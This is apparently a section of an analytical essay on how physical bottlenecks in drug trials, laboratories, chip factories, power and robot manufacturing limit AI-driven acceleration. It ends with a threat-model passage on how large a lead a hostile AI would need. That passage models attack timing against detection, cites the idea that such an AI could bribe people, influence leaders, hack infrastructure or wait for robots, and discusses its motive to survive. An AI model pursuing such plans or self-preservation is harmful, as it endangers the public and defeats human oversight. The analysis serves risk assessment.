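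### Rounds and parallel arms

Suppose a laboratory is looking for the best combination of drugs for a disease in mice. It tests 20 arms (groups that get different treatments) at a time, with ten mice in each. The mice take 12 weeks to respond, and people then take four weeks to analyse the results and plan the next round. The search takes five rounds. The table shows what an AI might change. The numbers of rounds are invented but plausible.

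| | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 arms | 5 | 16 | 80 | 1,000 |
| AI does the thinking instantly | 5 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 |
| It also runs 80 arms at a time | 3 | 12 | 36 | 2,400 |
| It also picks better combinations | 2 | 12 | 24 | 1,600 |

Instant thinking saves 20 weeks and needing fewer rounds saves another 36, which makes the AI 3.3 times as fast as the people. To take less than 12 weeks, it would have to skip the experiment or find an earlier sign that a treatment is working.

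### Why small effects need large samples

Ten mice per arm may be too few, because individuals differ and the differences can hide the effect of a treatment. For a comparison of two groups, a standard approximation is

n = 16 × (σ/d)²

Here *n* is the number of subjects in each group, *d* is the difference between the groups' averages that the researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level. Because *d* is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many subjects.

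A good example is rentosertib, a drug that AI helped design to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports a trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The company measured how much air the patients could force out of their lungs. The 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres, while the 17 on the placebo lost 20.

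That is a difference of almost 120 millilitres. The published margins of error imply a standard deviation of roughly 190 millilitres, and the 95% range for the difference is roughly −10 to 250 millilitres. So the trial, which was mainly meant to test safety, couldn't rule out that the drug does nothing for the lungs. By the formula, detecting a true difference of 120 millilitres takes about 40 patients per group, detecting 60 millilitres takes about 160, and detecting 30 millilitres takes about 640.

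The next trial will have 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. If the groups are equal in size and patients vary as much over a year as they did over 12 weeks, the trial could detect a difference of about 60 millilitres.

Larger samples take longer mainly because patients are hard to find. According to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), Insilico expects to need about 50 sites and to enrol the last patient in November 2028, 26 months after the first. That is one patient per site every four months. At the same rate, recruiting enough patients to detect a difference of 30 millilitres would take almost nine years.

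If an AI found a way to measure lung function that halved the standard deviation, the trial would need only a quarter as many patients. The AI could also search medical records for suitable patients, if hospitals let it.

### Eleven years of rentosertib

Work on the drug began with a search for a target, a molecule in the body that it could act on. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI software ranked a protein called TNIK first among the candidates. Other software then designed molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the promising ones. The first molecules stuck to TNIK well, but liver extracts broke them down too quickly, so the designers had to improve them.

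The table follows the drug from there to its planned approval.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the drug | August 2019 – February 2021 | 18 |
| Tests in animals and other preparation | February 2021 – November 2021 | 9 |
| First safety tests in people | November 2021 – December 2022 | 13 |
| Gap | December 2022 – April 2023 | 4 |
| Phase 2a trial, 71 patients | April 2023 – August 2024 | 16 |
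| Gap | August 2024 – September 2026 | 25 |
| Phase 3 trial, 320 patients (planned) | September 2026 – December 2029 | 39 |
| Application and review (planned) | December 2029 – September 2030 | 9 |
| Total | | 133 |

Most of the early dates come from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. Another company page, about the first human test on eight volunteers, dates the choice of the candidate to December 2020, two months earlier. The end date of the safety tests comes from the registry entry *A Phase 1, Evaluate the Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of INS018_055*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first Phase 3 patient received a dose in September 2026. The later dates come from the plan that Proffitt reports.

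Finding the target and designing the drug took only 14% of the total time, and part of that was laboratory work. If an AI had done all of this instantly, the whole path would have been 1.16 times as fast. AI had already shortened this stage, which the company says usually takes two and a half to four years. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

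Thinking could shorten some other stages too. The gaps and the final review add up to 38 months. That time includes analysing results, planning trials and writing applications, but also raising money and waiting for permission. Removing all 38 months as well as the design stage would leave 77 months, a speed-up of 1.7 times. That is about the most an AI could gain while running the same tests at the same pace.

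It could gain more by skipping a test. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico went to Phase 3 in China without a Phase 2b trial, which is usually used to confirm the effect and choose a dose. This saves a round of testing but makes the large trial riskier, especially after such an uncertain result in 71 patients.

Rentosertib will have taken almost nine years from its first human test to approval if everything goes to plan, and other drugs take about as long. OpenAI cites a median of 8.3 years for the clinical development of innovative drugs. Only 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach approval, so a company has to test about 13 drugs for each one approved. As in the earlier example of a drug search, an AI would therefore save much more by choosing better candidates than by designing each one faster.

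### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case that AI could speed up biology despite such delays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, producing 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that does everything a human biologist does, including designing experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out, rather than just a tool for analysing data. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A few researchers make a surprising share of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier.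 Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Millions of very skilled researchers would probably miss fewer such chances.

The argument from repeated success is weaker than it looks, because scientists who make one great discovery get more money, better equipment and the best students, which help them make another. But the CRISPR example is persuasive and resembles Swanson's fish oil work.

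Amodei says intelligence isn't enough on its own, just as an air force's pilots are little use without planes. He lists five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these over time, but never all of them. He was very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year.

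Some critics thought his estimate was too low because he says little about AI that keeps improving far beyond the best human scientists. He answered that AI would probably improve itself, but that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns when the other factors are scarce. The rentosertib dates support him for work that involves living things.

"Ten times faster" can mean ten times as many discoveries or a tenth of the wait for each. Suppose companies start testing ten drugs a year, in trials that take eight years. If AI raises the number to 100 a year, and there are enough patients and doctors for the trials, approvals will also rise tenfold, but not until eight years later. The delay would repeat wherever one treatment builds on what doctors learned from testing another.

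So a lot depends on whether trials can get shorter. Amodei thinks many are slow because the drugs barely work, and the sample-size formula supports this. If rentosertib had twice the effect the Phase 3 trial is designed to detect, 80 patients would be enough, and recruiting them at the planned rate would take six and a half months instead of 26.

The covid vaccines show how fast a trial can go. Pfizer and BioNTech gave the first injections in their large trial in July 2020 and had their final result on effectiveness in November. By then, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with covid, compared with 8 in the vaccine group. The researchers didn't have to wait long for cases because the disease was spreading widely and made people ill within days. A trial for lung scarring would take longer because the scarring develops over years.

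In a later interview, Amodei speculated that trials might take one year as AI gets better at designing drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, objected that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. For this kind of disease, the arithmetic supports Teslo's objection. Even the 80-patient trial would take about a year and a half, because each patient must take the drug for 52 weeks.

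One commenter at Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, replied that a very capable AI wouldn't have to rely on trials in the same way. It might get answers 100 times faster from accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. If such a test agreed with human trials 99% of the time, most of the waiting would be over before human trials began.

That is the best answer to Teslo, but it assumes that someone has shown the fast test to be reliable, which takes slow trials. Fast tests have misled doctors before. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed them, but when researchers counted deaths in a trial, patients on two of the drugs were dying at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

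Simulations of cells are also at an early stage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes "virtual cell" models, which aim to predict how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes, as a new frontier. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven AI models that predict the effects of changing gene activity, and none did better than deliberately simple formulas. Newer models may well do better, but a 99% reliable substitute for a patient looks a long way off.

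### More ideas than anyone can test

If experiments are the bottleneck, scientists who use AI should be collecting ideas faster than they can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, looked for signs of this. It combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific AI models and a survey of scientists.

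The survey covered 637 researchers in the US and Britain. They reported saving almost seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of all respondents, and almost a third of those in engineering and the physical sciences, said physical experiments or data collection held them back.

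Of the researchers who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking what it produced. In mathematics, checking means going through a proof, but in biology it can mean running the experiment, so researchers still have to do the work AI was supposed to save them.

The survey is useful evidence about where scientists feel stuck, but weaker evidence about how fast science is moving. The researchers surveyed came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy AI users. They also estimated their own savings, which people are often bad at doing.

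A backlog of untested ideas can also grow while testing speeds up. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and tests all of them. If AI raises that to 20 ideas and 12 tests a month, the backlog grows by eight ideas a month, even though the laboratory is testing 20% faster.

The quality of the untested ideas also matters, but the survey didn't measure it. Mihai Codreanu, one of the survey's leaders, told Gamble that many seem worth considering. If an AI could reliably pick the best ideas, a long list would help, because the laboratory would spend its limited time on better experiments.

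AI doesn't seem to be very good at judging research ideas yet. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Other AI models that judged the same ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model that the researchers trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and was about as consistent as human reviewers. So AI can learn experts' taste, but that taste may not be the best guide to what is true, because the experts preferred ideas that resembled their own.

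Records of how scientists use AI fit the survey fairly well. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the scientific messages that the average academic in the study sent to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to Radar Digital (2026), Anthropic estimated that current AI could roughly double output in computational fields and that AI might eventually raise scientific output by up to 16 times, with laboratory work limiting the gains in biology and chemistry. Anthropic sells AI to scientists, though its lower estimate for laboratory sciences goes against its commercial interest.

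### Laboratories that run themselves

Self-driving laboratories might test ideas fast enough where people can't. In these laboratories, robots carry out the experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. A laboratory that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. This helps most when people's time is the limit, and hardly at all when the experiment has to wait for a biological process, such as mice growing.

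Some of the larger gains have come from collecting more data from each experiment. In 2025, a team led by Milad Abolhasani at North Carolina State University described a system that makes materials in a continuous flow of liquid. Earlier versions waited for each reaction to finish before measuring it. The new one keeps changing the mixture and takes a measurement every half second, which gave the team at least ten times as much data in the same time without speeding up the reactions.

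Language models have started to direct this kind of work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested them in six rounds, and the AI reduced the cost of the protein by 40%. An average round covered 6,000 mixtures, far more than a person could prepare by hand. But the experiment was well suited to robots, since each reaction fits in a tiny well on a plastic plate and the protein is easy to measure because it glows. People still had to prepare the ingredients and load the machines.

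In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026), Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets. It succeeded for 14 of them, and between 22% and 35% of its designs worked. At 22%, a laboratory that tests 12 designs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. If only 1 in 1,000 worked, it would need to test about 3,000 for the same chance. This calculation treats the designs as independent, but the complete failure on one target suggests they aren't. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug.

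Automation can produce mistakes faster when nobody checks the results properly. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, tried to make 58 materials in 17 days and reported 41 successes. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reviewed the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The robots had made something in each case, but the software had misread many of the X-ray measurements, and much of what it identified as new was probably already known.

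Automated laboratories still can't do many experiments. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford University, told Hall that they are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive. An AI could design better and cheaper robots, but somebody would have to build them.

### Whether better designs need fewer experiments

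An AI that has to learn from the physical world, or act in it, can go only as fast as the world responds, a limit we can call the embodied bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues say that the number and kind of connections an AI has to the world will matter greatly, but they leave predictions about robotics out of their paper.

The usual reply is that a better designer needs fewer experiments, and drug design offers some support for this. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules in each programme, while traditional programmes often test thousands. The proteins that Claude designed also offer some support. In principle, a good enough designer could get everything right the first time.

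Some experiments look for effects nobody expected, and a better design doesn't make them much smaller. If *n* patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). So even if 40 patients on a drug are enough to prove that it works, a side effect that kills 1 patient in 14 could still have gone unnoticed. To rule out one that kills 1 in 1,000, doctors need about 3,000 patients with no such deaths.

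An AI that understood the body perfectly wouldn't need those 3,000 patients, but people would have to trust its predictions without a trial. An AI with a long record of correct predictions might earn that trust, though confirming each one would take a trial.

Even with AI, side effects that take ten years to appear would take ten years to observe. But regulators already approve some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence and require the company to keep studying them afterwards. Patients who would otherwise die within a few years may reasonably accept the risk of unknown long-term side effects, and an AI with a very promising drug would have a strong case for asking them to.

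## Checking the physical execution

After a drug passes its trials, a company still has to make and deliver it, which takes machines, ingredients, energy, transport, staff who know the equipment and permission to sell the drug. Most plans that change the material world need the same kinds of inputs in different amounts. Even with a perfect plan, an AI would have to wait for whichever input takes longest to get, as people do.

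### Sorting actions by physical need

The table orders some actions by how much they need besides a plan. The times in the first three rows are rough guesses.

| Action | What it needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Updating software that is already running | Access to the computers | Minutes |
| Hiring people for work they know how to do | Money and willing workers | Days or weeks |
| Making a new part on existing machines | Materials, a supplier and delivery | Weeks |
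| Converting a car factory to a new product | New equipment and retrained staff | 6–10 months |
| Building an ordinary factory | Land, permits, builders and equipment | 6–12 months in China, two years or more in most Western countries |
| Building a chip factory | All of these, plus some of the most complex machines in the world | 3–5 years to full production |

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the times for ordinary factories. Ford took 8–10 months to convert a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles. Tesla's factory in Shanghai produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began.

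Faster thinking helps much more at the top of the table than at the bottom. By Amdahl's law, if planning a chip factory takes six months and everything else takes four years, instant planning makes the project only about 1.1 times as fast.

### Chip factories, memory and power

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. According to SemiWiki, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in 2026 that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production, with "no shortcuts."

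TSMC's experience in Arizona fits this. Chen (2026) recounts in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the company announced plans in 2020 to build factories in the US. The first one began commercial production in the last quarter of 2024, Focus Taiwan reported. Labor was a constraint as well as money. In 2023 TSMC blamed a delay on a shortage of skilled workers and sent technicians from Taiwan.

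GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the second Arizona factory should reach volume production in the second half of 2027. TSMC started building the fifth on December 4, 2026, and has given no date for its first chips. The company also has a plan for Texas, but a factory that is only a proposal today will matter mainly in the 2030s, as Downing's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (2026) indicates.

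Until new factories open, AI companies can get more chips only by outbidding other buyers, and this is already happening with memory. IDC (2025), a market research firm, reported that memory makers had moved production from consumer devices to AI data centres. A year later, IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports that IDC expects phones to cost 29% more on average in 2026 than in 2025 and does not expect supply to ease until the second half of 2028.

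Outbidding other buyers can quickly increase AI's share of a fixed supply, but only up to a limit. If AI already uses half, taking the rest would only double its share and would leave none for new phones or laptops. AI's electricity use could grow by a much larger factor, because AI uses a much smaller share of the electricity supply.

Data centres are faster to build than chip factories. Elon Musk's company xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to get 100,000 AI chips running in Memphis, Tennessee. It saved time by using an empty appliance factory and bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for enough power from the grid. The turbines ran for about a year before the company had an air-quality permit for them. Local officials said temporary turbines didn't need one, but environmental groups disagreed.

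Power is harder to find for larger projects. An AI chip and its share of the server draw about 1.5 kilowatts, so a million chips need about 1.5 gigawatts, the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation. A company can avoid some of that wait with its own generators, but it must compete for turbines.

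### The state of robots

An AI that could control robots well would depend less on human hands, but the world doesn't yet have many useful robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid (human-shaped) robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but these robots can't do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. Robotic arms are far more useful. Manufacturers made about 570,000 of them, but production has been doubling only every eight years.

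Better software could suddenly make humanoid robots useful, but factories would then need time to produce them. The scarcest parts are reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind, and the world makes about three million of those a year. Even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025.

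Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Making ten million a year would require about as much factory space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. If those ten million robots worked day and night, they would work as many hours as roughly 1% of the world's workforce.

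These estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly ignore robots that build other robots, so they could be too low. History suggests that a determined government can speed up production a lot, though with a delay. In the Second World War, the US took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, despite huge public spending.

### What ten doublings take

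If robots can build more robots and factories, output can grow exponentially. With a doubling time of *T*, growing *N*-fold takes

t = T × log₂(N)

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or 20 months at one every two months. A forecast of explosive growth therefore depends heavily on the doubling time and on whether it gets shorter.

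*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) uses two methods to tentatively estimate that the first doubling of a fully automated robot industry would take about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

1. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only more buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to match what they already had. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to reduce this to a year or less.
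2. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it worked day and night, and twice as well as the average manual worker, it could produce $240,000 of value a year and pay for itself in five months. New factories would raise the cost, which lengthens this to one or two years, but cheap AI labour might bring it back to about one.

Both methods are crude. The first counts a dollar of breakfast cereal as equal to a dollar of machine tools, and the second assumes a robot that doesn't exist yet. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and at the end of the appendix they put the likely first doubling time at "a few years".

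They expect later doublings to be faster, because manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. They guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The table shows how this affects the time needed for a thousandfold increase if the first doubling takes a year.

| Growth rate doubles after | Time for ten doublings |
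|---|---|
| Every doubling | 2 years |
| Every 3 doublings | 5.4 years |
| Every 5 doublings | 7.5 years |
| Never | 10 years |

Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. The comparison shows that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. But fruit flies eat food that is already there, while robot factories would have to make their own steel and chips.

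### Counting what every industry needs

The most careful estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. This let him calculate how fast the whole system could grow if it used its output to expand, while accounting for the fact that some products, such as cereal, can't be used as machinery.

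His answer is also about one doubling a year. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work and that production methods stay as they were in 2017. The US economy grows much more slowly today because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would have no workers. If half of all output went to people and half to expansion, the doubling time would be about 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's longer analysis, estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if factories adapt their methods to robots.

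Binder doesn't expect the economy to start at this speed, because today it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that machinery production could double within months. Energy production would take about four years to double once and about two more to double again, because power plants are expensive and the industry is already large, with little slack. Even if every worker were replaced, the first few years would look more like a wartime build-up than an explosion.

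These are calculations of what is possible under full automation, so the four years start only when machines can do every necessary job, including mining, welding and repairing power lines. Today's humanoid robots are far from being able to do all this.

### Objections to yearly doublings

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, to the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast.

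One bottleneck is any job robots can't do. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Jones and Tonetti's similar example allowed only a 3.6-fold increase because it didn't move the freed workers. Binder's argument is convincing if the last task is sweeping floors, but much weaker if it is adjusting a chip-making machine, which takes years to learn.

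Davidson and Hadshar point out that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. Binder adds that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would do little harm. He expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and the switch to solar and nuclear power to lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years.

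New mines are slow to open as well as expensive, often taking more than ten years to go from discovery to production. In the past, that was fast enough because demand took decades to double. An economy that doubles every year would need a mine's output long before it opened, unless AI could greatly shorten exploration, financing and permitting.

The long wait for new factories has a less obvious effect. The machines that start work today were paid for by the smaller economy of some years ago. If the growth rate without any wait is *r*, and new equipment takes *L* years to start producing, the actual growth rate *g* is given by

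g = r × e^(−gL)

With *r* set so that output would double every year without a wait, the results are as follows.

| Wait before new equipment produces anything | Doubling time | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 10 years |
| 6 months | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years | 24 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 31 years |

If the whole economy took as long to expand as chip factories take to build, growth would be very fast rather than explosive. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck because of this delay. Binder replied that chips are a small part of what an automated economy needs, so it could make up for the delay by starting many more chip factories early. He added that he hadn't examined the industry in detail.

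The concern about chip supply seems reasonable, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and its suppliers would have to expand too. But robots may be able to use older kinds of chip, which many more factories can make. In that case, a shortage of advanced chips would slow the growth of AI more than the growth of industry.

### Three loops and their ceilings

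AI could increase its own computing power as well as the number of robots. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better machines to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. Each loop produces more effective compute, which can run more or better AI to continue the work.

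*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the same three authors, estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each loop could go.

| Loop | Main wait | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | About 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips, many months | About 6 |
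| Chip production | Building new factories, years | About 5 with energy captured on Earth, and another 9 with all of the sun's output |

The software figure is the least certain. A person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and colleagues assume that training an AI as good as top human experts would take 10²⁹, so matching the brain's efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. They add 4 to 12 more because better data and algorithms could make AI more efficient than the brain. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, and 13 is the midpoint.

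The chip technology figure is based on physics. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, and the minimum energy needed to erase information would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹. Computing that avoids erasing information might exceed this limit.

Energy limits chip production. Davidson and colleagues put AI's share of the world's electricity in early 2025 at 0.1–0.3% and suppose it could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Multiplying these two factors gives 300,000, or slightly more than five orders of magnitude. AI's electricity use has grown since early 2025, so some of this room is already used up.

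The three figures add up to 24 orders of magnitude, counting only what is possible on Earth. At the recent pace of about tenfold growth a year, AI would take 24 years to use them up. Even if the estimate is far too high, physical limits are unlikely to keep AI from outpacing people in the next decade.

The waits matter much sooner. Increasing chip production 100,000-fold takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years at one doubling a year. Software can grow much faster, but people disagree about whether better algorithms alone can keep progress accelerating. The chip production loop is the slowest to start, but Davidson and colleagues think it is more likely to sustain itself, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many factories. They give it an 80% chance of accelerating, compared with 50% for software, assuming regulation and conflict don't interfere.

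Software progress might slow down after a short burst, and AI might become far more capable only after years of building factories and power plants. People discuss this possibility less often than a sudden explosion in AI capability. It would give people time to notice and respond, though they might also come to depend on the growth.

### Permission

Many of these steps need somebody's consent. Teslo (2026) argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that AI companies underestimate this. Her simplest example is housing. People have known for decades how to build better homes, yet housing is more expensive than ever because political will is lacking.

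Medicine provides another example. In 2025, doctors treated a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing therapy designed for him alone. According to Teslo, scientists have the science they need to help the next child, but can't easily do it because manufacturing costs too much, partly due to regulation. She also cites Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), the long fall in new drugs per dollar of research, which continued even as scientific tools improved enormously.

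Eroom's law is weaker evidence than the other two. Drugs may have become more expensive to develop partly because companies found the easy ones first, and better thinking could help with that scientific problem. Teslo notes that the decline in research productivity seems to have eased in the last decade, partly thanks to genetics. Housing is a better example because building more of it doesn't require a scientific discovery.

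An employee of an AI company told her that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive", so it could overcome such obstacles by persuading people. In experiments, AI systems have been more persuasive than human experts in written conversations, but these experiments measured individual opinions and donations. A homeowner who opposes a power line may understand the argument for it and still not want it next to the garden. Many approvals also need several bodies to agree. If a project needs ten independent approvals and an AI has an 80% chance of winning each, it has about an 11% chance of getting all ten.

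Binder answers that the project can move. If 50 places each independently had that 11% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree would be more than 99%. He expects companies to build automated factories wherever the rules allow them, and other places to follow when they see the profits. Davidson and colleagues similarly expect countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, to play a larger part if AI progress comes to depend on factories.

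Teslo's own evidence partly supports this. Chinese biotechnology companies now account for more than half of the licensing deals that large Western drug companies make, up from none ten years ago. She treats this as a natural experiment in the effects of faster trials. The shift shows that rules can slow research, but also that research moves elsewhere when they do.

Moving is harder when the necessary machines are in countries with strict rules. China has wanted ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines for years, but export controls have kept them out. Some of the places with the weakest rules also lack the power, suppliers or trained staff an AI would need. These obstacles protect against plans that depend on advanced chips much more than against plans that need only ordinary equipment.

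### Using people and machines that already exist

An AI that can hire people doesn't have to wait for robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin with AI guiding human workers, who would wear cameras and microphones so that it could advise them in real time. They estimate that this advice could double what each worker produces, that better-run companies could triple it again, and that the number of manual workers could double as office jobs disappear. Together these would multiply output by 12, which they round to 10.

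The estimate looks optimistic. The best companies are more productive partly because they have better equipment, which advice can't supply. Office workers might also refuse to become builders, and many people would hate taking orders through an earpiece all day. Even a crew with perfect instructions has to wait for concrete to harden. Still, a twofold gain across an economy would be enormous, and it could begin as soon as the software was good enough.

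Existing machines can also help, mainly by running for longer hours. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that running all equipment day and night would cut the time for the first doubling of energy from 4.3 years to 2.4 if new plants started work immediately. With construction times included, the figure is about four years. Dismantling existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, because people still need most of what they produce, and much of the rest is housing.

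A single project can gain much more than a whole economy can, because it needs only a small share of the world's machines. Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops rather than traditional factories, and Denain and Rivière report that output grew to more than two million drones a year. An AI with money could place orders with hundreds of suppliers at once without owning a factory.

How much an AI gains in the physical world therefore depends mostly on the scale of its plan. If it needs a few thousand parts and some willing contractors, it could move almost as fast as it can think and get things shipped. If it needs a thousand times as many robots, it would probably need years even after solving every technical problem. In both cases it would compete with people who already own the factories and can use AI to run them.

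## Asking how large a lead a catastrophe would need

An AI that needs years to build factories could still do terrible harm before it has built any. The limits on overall progress suggest that it couldn't quickly outpace humanity at everything, but a lead in one domain could be enough for a catastrophe if it lasted until the damage was done and people responded too slowly.

### The sufficient-lead argument

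The argument has four premises.

1. In at least one domain, a lead would be enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. An AI, or people using one, could gain that lead despite the bottlenecks.
3. They could finish the attack before anyone noticed it and responded effectively.
4. They would choose to attack.

Bottlenecks tell us little about whether anyone would choose to attack, which depends on the goals of the AI and its users. The rest of the argument is largely about time. An attack succeeds if

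A < D + R

*A* is the time the attacker needs, *D* is the time until defenders notice, and *R* is the time they then need to stop the attack. Humanity's overall speed at solving problems matters only if it shortens *D* or *R*. The table shows an invented example, in days.

| | A | D | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 40 | 30 | Attack succeeds by 10 days |
| Attacker saves 10 days of thinking | 50 | 40 | 30 | Attack succeeds by 20 days |
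| Attacker must also wait 40 days, in plain sight | 90 | 40 | 30 | Defenders succeed by 20 days |
| Attacker must also wait 40 days, in secret | 90 | 80 | 30 | Attack succeeds by 20 days |

A bottleneck that nearly doubles the attacker's time therefore protects nobody if defenders don't notice the attack any sooner before it happens.

### Whether one domain is enough

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect the risk from AI to rise steadily as it gets better at individual abilities such as hacking and persuasion. They think there may be no definite moment when AI reaches human level. A hostile AI wouldn't need a body to do harm, because it could pay people, influence leaders or break into infrastructure.

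They also argue that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, such an AI would depend on human industry for electricity and chips, so if it wanted to survive, it would have a strong reason not to destroy that industry. This offers some protection, but not against a terrorist who uses AI, and the AI could wait for better robots.

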